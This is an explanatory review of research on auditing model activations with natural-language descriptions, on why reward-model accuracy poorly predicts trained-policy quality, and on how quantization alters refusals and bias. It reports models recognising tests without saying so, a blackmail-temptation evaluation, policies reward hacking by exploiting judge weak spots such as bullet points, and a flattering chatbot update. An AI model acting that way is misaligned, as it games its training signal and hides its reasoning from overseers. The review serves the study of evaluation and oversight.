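### Reading for themes and checking by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for themes and do not recommend taking single claims at face value. They give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which were more likely to be true in their tests. Suppose that 24% of detailed claims are true. If 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do (hypothetical rates), a recurring claim would be true 49% of the time, which is double the overall rate but still about even odds.

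Repetition also doesn't rule out a consistent error. An NLA that writes "Portugal" for every text about Peru would repeat the mistake at every token. And the tests of recurrence covered only claims about the text, which an auditor can check by reading it. Auditors are most interested in claims about what the model represents but doesn't mention, which are much harder to check.

Independent checks are therefore a better defense, and in several cases they confirmed what the NLA's descriptions had indicated. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions contained references to Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers looked for training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and found some. In another case, they edited a description of a half-finished poem to change the planned rhyme from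 "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts.

They used a similar approach for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Since nobody can observe this directly, they changed conditions that should affect it. NLA descriptions indicated awareness less often when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations away from awareness, and more often when they steered toward it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model's written output never mentioned a test. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the output did, partly because the researchers applied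 it to only 50 tokens of each long answer.

A tool that produces many false details can still be useful to an investigator who has time to check its suggestions. Continuous monitoring requires more accuracy because nobody can investigate every description. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, as of December 3, 2026, Anthropic wanted monitors that inspect activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written reasoning a less complete record. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

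## Reward model scores compared with the policies they train

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, but they want a policy that writes good answers. To find out how closely ranking accuracy is related to the quality of a policy's answers, researchers train the same language model with several reward models and compare how good the resulting policies' answers are. Some studies treat another reward model's scores as the true quality of the answers, which is cheap and gives every answer an exact score. Others use people's votes or standard tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. These measures are closer to what developers care about, but they cost more and usually allow fewer comparisons.

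### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the simulated version. A "gold" reward model labeled answers in place of people, proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then tracked the gold score of policies optimized against the proxies. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

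R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from.

The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The gain returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large as it was there. The proxy score can keep rising the whole time, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the peak.

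Larger policies gained less from this optimization but peaked at a similar divergence. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score but did not measurably raise its gold score. Overoptimization also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

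### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

These curves describe what happens as optimization against one proxy continues. A developer choosing between proxies needs to know whether the more accurate one produces the better policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

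They optimized the same Llama model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does change the model, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty. They then calculated the share of the attainable gain that each proxy delivered,

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)]

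where J is the average true score, π₀ the initial policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy and π\* the policy optimized against the truth.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always ranked second.

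In one idealized case, accuracy would tell a developer everything. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy score and the true score, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where π is the number 3.14, and an answer whose proxy score is s above average has an expected true score ρ²s above average. At an accuracy of 75%, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths of it is. Stronger optimization never lowers the true score.

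Some of Wen and colleagues' pairs behaved roughly like this. When one of the ten models served as the truth, true scores hardly fell as best-of-n sampling drew more answers, but with another they fell noticeably for almost every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. The errors in those pairs can't have been independent normal noise. They may have been heavy-tailed, like those in Kwa and colleagues' proof, or they may have depended on the content of the answer.

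### The choice of test answers and prompts

Accuracy also depends on which answers the reward model has to compare. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by their true scores and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n sampling when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good answers with middling ones. They attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further, so that most of its later answers have high true scores and the reward model's mistakes among those answers matter most.

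Taking a test's answers from the model that the developer is about to train did not consistently improve the test. With answers from that Llama model, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the mixed answers in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.

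The test prompts mattered more for PPO than for best-of-n sampling. As Wen and colleagues paraphrased a growing share of them, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers steadily weakened for PPO but changed little for best-of-n sampling. The difference between the methods was especially large in mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the quality of best-of-n answers to such prompts, but only 0.15 with the quality of the PPO policy's answers. PPO updates one set of weights on all prompts together, so errors on other kinds of prompts can also change how the policy does mathematics.

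### Why some reward errors do no harm

Ranking accuracy treats every wrong comparison as equally bad. Shang and colleagues' 2026 study of reward errors examines how reinforcement learning responds to individual errors, using a simplified policy with one prompt and a short list of possible answers, each with its own logit. If the answers have nothing in common, so that raising one logit leaves the others unchanged, policy gradient changes the logit of answer y at the rate

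π(y) · [r_P(y) − V]

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r_P(y) its proxy reward and V the policy's current average proxy reward. Algorithms such as PPO are refinements of this update.

An answer with a below-average proxy reward becomes less probable during training, whether its score is slightly or far too low. An error in such a score is therefore usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one. Wrong scores on very improbable answers barely matter because the factor π(y), the policy's probability of giving answer y, is close to zero.

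Errors on common answers of middling quality have a less obvious effect. In Shang and colleagues' main example, the best of five answers has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The other three have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0. If the policy trains on the true rewards, the logits of the two good answers start to grow at these rates:

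- Best answer: 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05
- Mediocre answer: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.4

The mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast because the policy produces that answer ten times as often. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer's probability falls at first. Once nearly all of the probability is on the mediocre answer, the average reward is about 0.8. The best answer's advantage is then only 0.2, and its logit grows in proportion to that advantage multiplied by a tiny probability, so training almost stops.

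Suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and all the other logits fall, so the policy moves straight to the best answer. This proxy is less accurate than the true reward, since it scores the mediocre answer no higher than three bad ones, but it trains the policy faster.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by using the mistaken rewards grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability p shrinks. The time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the true rewards, and at most as fast as 1/p with the mistaken ones. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when p becomes a million times smaller.

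The same mechanism can make an error harmful even without reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write bad answers because the proxy scores them highest. If the proxy gives a common bad answer a middling score, the policy may get stuck on that answer for a long time, even though the proxy ranks the best answer first.

Real answers do have things in common, which changes the result. If raising the mediocre answer's logit also raises the best answer's, the policy can still reach the best answer after favoring the mediocre one, but if it lowers the best answer's logit, the policy may never reach it.

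Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3 1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each often led the policy to learn only the easier one. When rewarded only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit is therefore risky when fully correct answers are rare at the start of training.

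### Reward models that give every answer nearly the same score

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores, the proxy and true rewards both rise slowly during training.

Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer with equal probability. A reward model that scores them 0.501 and 0.500 ranks them correctly, but the good answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025. With scores of 1 and 0, the rate is 0.25, a thousand times as high. A less accurate reward model with well-separated scores can therefore produce a better policy in a limited number of training steps. The spread of scores also depends on which answers a policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

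If a reward model's scores have a small overall scale, developers can divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This doesn't help if the model separates the answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues used this kind of normalization when they tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained four small language models with each of 13 published reward models on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, running each combination three times. They used another published reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, both to label the comparisons for measuring accuracy and to score the policies before and after training.

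The table gives the average gain in true reward for four of the 13 reward models. Gains are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM 3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
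| Gemma 2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

InternLM2 produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models on OLMo and the smallest on the other three policies, two of which ended up worse than they started. GRM was the best choice for those three policies and third from last for OLMo. The most accurate reward model, OffsetBias, was never the best choice. Choosing it would have lost 26% of the attainable gain on the larger Llama model and 3% on Qwen. Gemma had the lowest accuracy but produced the second-largest gain on two policies.

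A single accuracy figure cannot predict rankings that change this much from one policy to the next. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a harm-aware accuracy that depends on the policy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores every rejected answer below the policy's average, since such answers lose probability anyway. This measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers that the policy is likely to write did not consistently help.

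The prompts again made a large difference. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench, accuracy correlated negatively with the gains. ArmoRM supplied the labels for both sets of prompts, so a different standard of quality cannot explain the change.

These correlations are weak partly because the reward models chosen had similar accuracies. All 13 scored between 77.8% and 86.4% on the training prompts, and each accuracy was measured on only 500 comparisons, so chance would shift it by one or two points. But chance cannot explain why the same reward model is best for one policy and disastrous for another.

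### Policies that people voted on

ArmoRM is only a stand-in for human judgment, and possibly a poor one. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people compare the trained policies. They used nine well-known reward models to score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of Llama to favor the highest-scoring answer over one of the others, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

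The best of the nine policies scored 1,216 and the untrained Llama 1,178. On the usual Elo scale, a 38-point gap means users would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error, so several popular reward models had produced no detectable improvement.

Ranking accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts was even more predictive than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

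With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics across many categories, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. The test comparisons came from the same website as the final votes, which means accuracy measured agreement with much the same group of people who cast those votes.

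Accuracy on single comparisons predicted the quality of the trained policy much better than averages over many answers did. The researchers also used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots, and how closely this ranking matched people's had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, lists detailed results for hard prompts, where one of Skywork's reward models ranked the chatbots almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with people on only 57% of individual comparisons. The policy trained with it scored 1,173, slightly below the untrained model. Errors on single answers cancel in an average over thousands of answers, but training uses the scores of single answers.

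On the same hard prompts, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently scores answers by their length, matched human votes 60% of the time, more often than several real reward models did. Accuracy on votes therefore partly measures a preference for long answers. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlation with accuracy fell slightly. Votes can also reward flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

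### Good at picking answers and bad at training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward models both to pick answers and to train a policy. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The paper tests whether the scores are useful by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven standard tests. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked.

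They then trained Tulu with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The table shows five of the 17. The two columns of results come from different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other.

| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
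| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model that scored highest at picking answers barely improved the policy trained with it. Another reward model scored 23 points lower but produced one of the best policies.

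Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models and were trained on data similar to the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, in an order unrelated to the benchmark scores. The three reward models that started from Llama had the highest benchmark scores, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4. A lower KL penalty did not close the gap. Training a reward model only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, had an effect similar to starting from Llama, but smaller.

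The choice of reward models in a study can reverse the correlation. Across all 17, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark score and the result of PPO. Without the three worst, which were trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72. Accuracy identified the plainly broken reward models, but among the other 14, the more accurate ones tended to give worse PPO results.

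A shared starting point is probably not the whole explanation. Malik and colleagues trained one of the 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' experiment from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but it produced the second-smallest gain on the closely related Llama 3.2 1B. The PPO experiment also cannot show which difference between Llama and Tulu caused the poor results, because it included only three mismatched reward models of this kind, all from the same Llama model.

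### Two judges with the same accuracy

Newer reward models often write a rationale before giving a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks (for example, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2). They used each to train a copy of Qwen3 8B under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

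The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, someone writes about a presentation that went badly and gets two answers, one sympathetic with bullet points and the other cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points is scored as correct, but during training the policy can get the same reward by adding bullet points to any answer.

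Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each comparison and check whether the judge's rationale named the same decisive reasons. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, 37% to 62% failed this check, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then calculated a stricter accuracy, which counted a verdict only if it was correct and its rationale passed the check. Across the judges they tested, stricter accuracy correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

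The contrast depends heavily on the collapsed run. Across the six other judges, which Lai and colleagues' reported averages cover, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with the quality of the policy, and the stricter accuracy 0.81 to 0.92. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a decent guide for these six, but it did not detect the collapse, the failure that a developer would most want to avoid. The stricter measure did, but seven judges are too few to show that it would detect other failures. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference rationales itself, which favors judges that reason as it does, and a judge's written rationale may not be what produced its verdict.

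Training a judge for accuracy alone can make its rationales worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound rationales rose from 40% to 47%. When they also required a sound rationale, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on the outside tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 53.9 for Qwen3 8B before training.

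### Why the studies disagree

The correlations in these studies range from clearly negative to 0.87, partly because the researchers compared different sets of reward models. Wen and colleagues' ten models differed only in how many labels were wrong, and accuracy measures that difference best. Published reward models also differ in their starting points, training data and kinds of mistakes. Most of them are also decent, so their accuracies differ little. The correlation of 0.61 for PPO is therefore probably too optimistic for a developer choosing among published models.

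The amount of optimization seems to matter at least as much. Best-of-n sampling can raise the probability of an answer by at most a factor of n. If the policy writes an answer that the reward model badly overrates once in a million tries, best-of-16 sampling will return it at most 16 times in a million. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it keeps sampling from the updated policy, so a rare overrated answer can become common.

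This helps to explain why Frick and colleagues found a high correlation even though they trained their policies. Their reward models only ranked 16 answers that the original Llama had written, and never scored new answers from the policy. In this respect, the experiment was more like best-of-16 sampling than PPO. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

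Shang and colleagues' results could also depend on their use of ArmoRM as the ground truth. ArmoRM agreed with people on only 61% of comparisons on LMArena's hard prompts, so a policy that gained a lot by ArmoRM's scores might not have pleased people much more. But they found similar trends when they used another reward model as the ground truth and when a GPT model compared the policies' answers, so the weak correlations they found are probably not an artifact of ArmoRM. When policies are scored on outside tests, the average can hide losses on individual tests. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, training with one judge raised the policy's score for general conversation on the WildBench test from 73 to 84, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 68 to 58.

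### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is a good guide for choosing a reward model that will pick the best of several answers, since the test measures something similar. It also identifies reward models that are too poor to train with. For choosing among decent models to use in reinforcement learning, a leaderboard score on prompts unlike the training prompts may be worse than no score. A test with prompts similar to the training prompts is more useful, and the score in the weakest category is more useful than the average.

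Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the reward model. Even then, the two runs with Qwen3 8B seemed to be going equally well, judging by their own reward, and only the periodic outside tests showed that one was failing.

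## Quantized models compared with their originals, answer by answer

Developers often approve a quantized model because its average scores match the original's. But two models can have the same average and still give different answers. Paired testing looks for such differences by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers one at a time. A hypothetical test of 100 questions might come out like this:

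| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Both models score 70%, but the quantized one gets 10 questions wrong that the original got right and 10 right that the original got wrong, so its flip rate is 20%. The same table can be used for a safety test, with refusals in place of correct answers.

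### Why gains and losses often cancel

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flip counting for compressed language models, which means counting the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Felicio mentions forerunners, though, such as 2019 work by Hooker and colleagues on which examples a model stops getting right after compression. Dutta's team tested six quantization methods on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

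Quantization produces roughly as many gains as losses, even though there are usually more right answers to lose and a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the models' confidence. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers to a multiple-choice test and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if the original got 60 of 100 questions right, the quantized model would lose 3 right answers and change about 5 wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers became right, the score would fall by less than half a point.

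Reward models can show the same pattern. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, ran 2,985 comparisons of answers through eight reward models and their 4-bit copies. One copy, of a 1-billion-parameter model, lost 60 correct decisions and gained 59, so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Another, of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, lost 258 and gained only 110, so its accuracy fell by 5 points.

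They model rounding as random noise, with standard deviation σ, in the difference m between two answers' scores. If the noise is normal, a comparison flips with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% when the difference equals σ and 2% when it is twice as large. The formula predicted too many flips for every reward model that outputs a single score, but at least 89% of flips did occur where the difference was below 2σ. In one family of models, the share of comparisons that close fell from 25% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7% at 8 billion.

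Many flips have no consequences. When Shewale and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, quantization changed the chosen solution for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and method. The final answer changed for only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems, because many of the solutions reached the same answer.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

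Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which statisticians have used since 1947 for before-and-after comparisons. The test ignores every question on which the two models agree. If quantization made the model neither better nor worse, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. One would then expect about ten losses and ten gains in 20 flips, and the probability of at least 16 losses would be 0.6%.

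Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(flip rate / number of questions). With 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%, this is 1.0 percentage point. If both models score near 50%, treating their scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which could lead someone to dismiss a real decline as noise. Even with pairing, a test with 500 questions and a flip rate of 5% to 10% can reliably detect only differences of at least 2.8 to 4.0 points, according to *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026).

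Kübler and colleagues criticize Dutta's team for treating flips as a sign of damage, because flips also occur without compression. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. The same model can therefore give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside other requests, even if it always picks the most probable token.

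### The noise baseline

Chat models usually sample their tokens, which adds many more flips. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable token, and 23.6% at temperature 1, where it samples from its unaltered probabilities.

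Repeated runs therefore provide a baseline for the number of flips to expect by chance. If the original refuses a prompt with probability p, two of its runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. If the quantized model refuses with probability q, the two models disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two models' own disagreement rates leaves

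p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

so flips in excess of the baseline reflect real changes in the probability of refusal.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared chat models with their 4-bit copies on 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. Two sampled runs of the same original disagreed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5 3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. The original and its 4-bit copy disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%, respectively. Neither increase was statistically significant, so a report that 4-bit quantization "changed 19% of Llama's safety decisions" would have been describing almost entirely sampling noise.

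The total flip rate is a poor way to detect a systematic loss of refusals. If quantization lowered the probability of refusal by 6 points on every prompt, from p to q, then (p − q)² would be 0.0036, which adds less than half a point to the flip rate. Refusals lost minus refusals gained would be 6 points. This difference is the better measure of lost safety because random flips cancel in it, while the total measures how closely the copy reproduces individual answers.

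If the original and quantized models both always take the most probable token, rerunning the original on the same machine produces identical text, so the rerun is not a useful baseline. Kaya used an 8-bit copy as the baseline instead. Between 3% and 10% of its replies were labeled differently from the original's, but no model's rate of harmful replies changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

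### Flips between biased and unbiased answers

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with five quantized copies of each on 13 datasets that test for social bias. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. On most datasets, 10% to 20% of the original models' uncertain answers changed after quantization, compared with less than 2% of their confident ones.

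The 21% comes from multi-turn conversations that an automated judge labeled. On some other open-ended datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes this judge reported were real, so the 21% may be too high. But 13% to 14% of responses also flipped on two multiple-choice datasets, which needed no judge. The study did not measure how often the originals would flip on their own. Its 8-bit copies give a rough idea, since only about 2% of their bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

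Averages across all groups can also hide changes for particular groups. In a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 14B, the rate of biased responses about short people fell by 14.1%, and in a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B, the rate about men rose by 18.6%. These are the most extreme results from many combinations of model and group, so chance probably inflated them.

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) looked for new bias using 12,148 multiple-choice questions that do not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong when the text gives only their ages. The correct choice is always "unknown". Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions, producing 911,100 records. The table shows the share of questions to which the original never gave a stereotypical answer but the quantized copy gave at least one, with the rise in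 perplexity for comparison.

| Model | New bias, 8 bits | New bias, 4 bits | New bias, 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 28% |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that standard metrics miss these changes. That is fair for Mistral at 4 bits, but at 3 bits perplexity rose by 10% to 83%, which would alarm most developers. Perplexity was still a poor guide to which model gained more bias. It rose more for Qwen than for Mistral at both precisions, although Qwen developed about a third as much new bias.

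Selecting only questions to which the original gave no stereotypical answers also inflates the count, because the number of such answers can only rise from zero. If the original had a 5% chance of giving one on each try, it would give none in five tries 77% of the time, and then at least one in the next five tries 23% of the time, even without quantization. The low figures at 8 bits suggest that such questions were rare, although the 8-bit copies reused the same random seeds, which makes their answers more alike than those of independent runs.

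The averages, which do not depend on this selection, moved in the same direction. From the original precision to 3 bits, stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% of all answers and "unknown" fell from 76% to 63%, so the models answered somewhat less cautiously.

The changes were even more lopsided in Bonsai-27B, a model with 1-bit weights that its developers trained from Qwen3.6-27B. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that Bonsai-27B endorsed biased text on 61 prompts where the full-precision model never had, and stopped endorsing it on only 6.

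### Refusals lost to a quantized cache

As a model writes, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations this cache can take up more memory than anything else, and developers often quantize it without quantizing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance after quantization.

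With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. Other models failed at very different precisions. Qwen2.5 7B began to collapse at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

Perplexity was an unreliable warning. It would have revealed Qwen's collapse, since it rose to 1,803 times its original value at 6 bits. But Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen to 31.

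This measure counts lost refusals but not new ones. A model that refused 60 of 100 requests, then dropped 6 of those refusals and added 6 others, would score 10% with no change in its refusal rate. Such offsetting changes are unlikely to explain the large figures, because ordinary noise was small on these requests. With a uniform 8-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost just 0.2% of its refusals.

At very low precision, the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed the rise in refusals of safe requests.

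Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the small number of directions in the activations that control refusal. In some models, refusal depends on small values that rounding wipes out because a few other coordinates are very large. Giving each group of coordinates its own step size restored most refusals in those models, but did not help reliably in others.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

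A developer with many quantized copies might run safety tests only on those whose answers had visibly deteriorated. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the formats included llama.cpp formats at several precisions, as well as 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

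In nine of the 51 cases, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or dropped by no more than 2 points. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The largest drop in refusals was in the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. The score measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model this small by that much, so the rise probably reflects a change in style or length.

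Each of 36 pairs of a quality metric and a safety metric also had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because mixed signs would be normal even if quality and safety were unrelated. The signs would then agree across all six models only about 3% of the time. The mixed signs do rule out a relationship strong and consistent enough for quality metrics to replace safety tests.

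By contrast, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format in llama.cpp, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 percentage points, although one of the six models failed the study's wider safety checks in that format. Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge on 90% of them. The new labels did not change the category of any of the nine cases.

### Evidence that 4-bit weights are usually harmless

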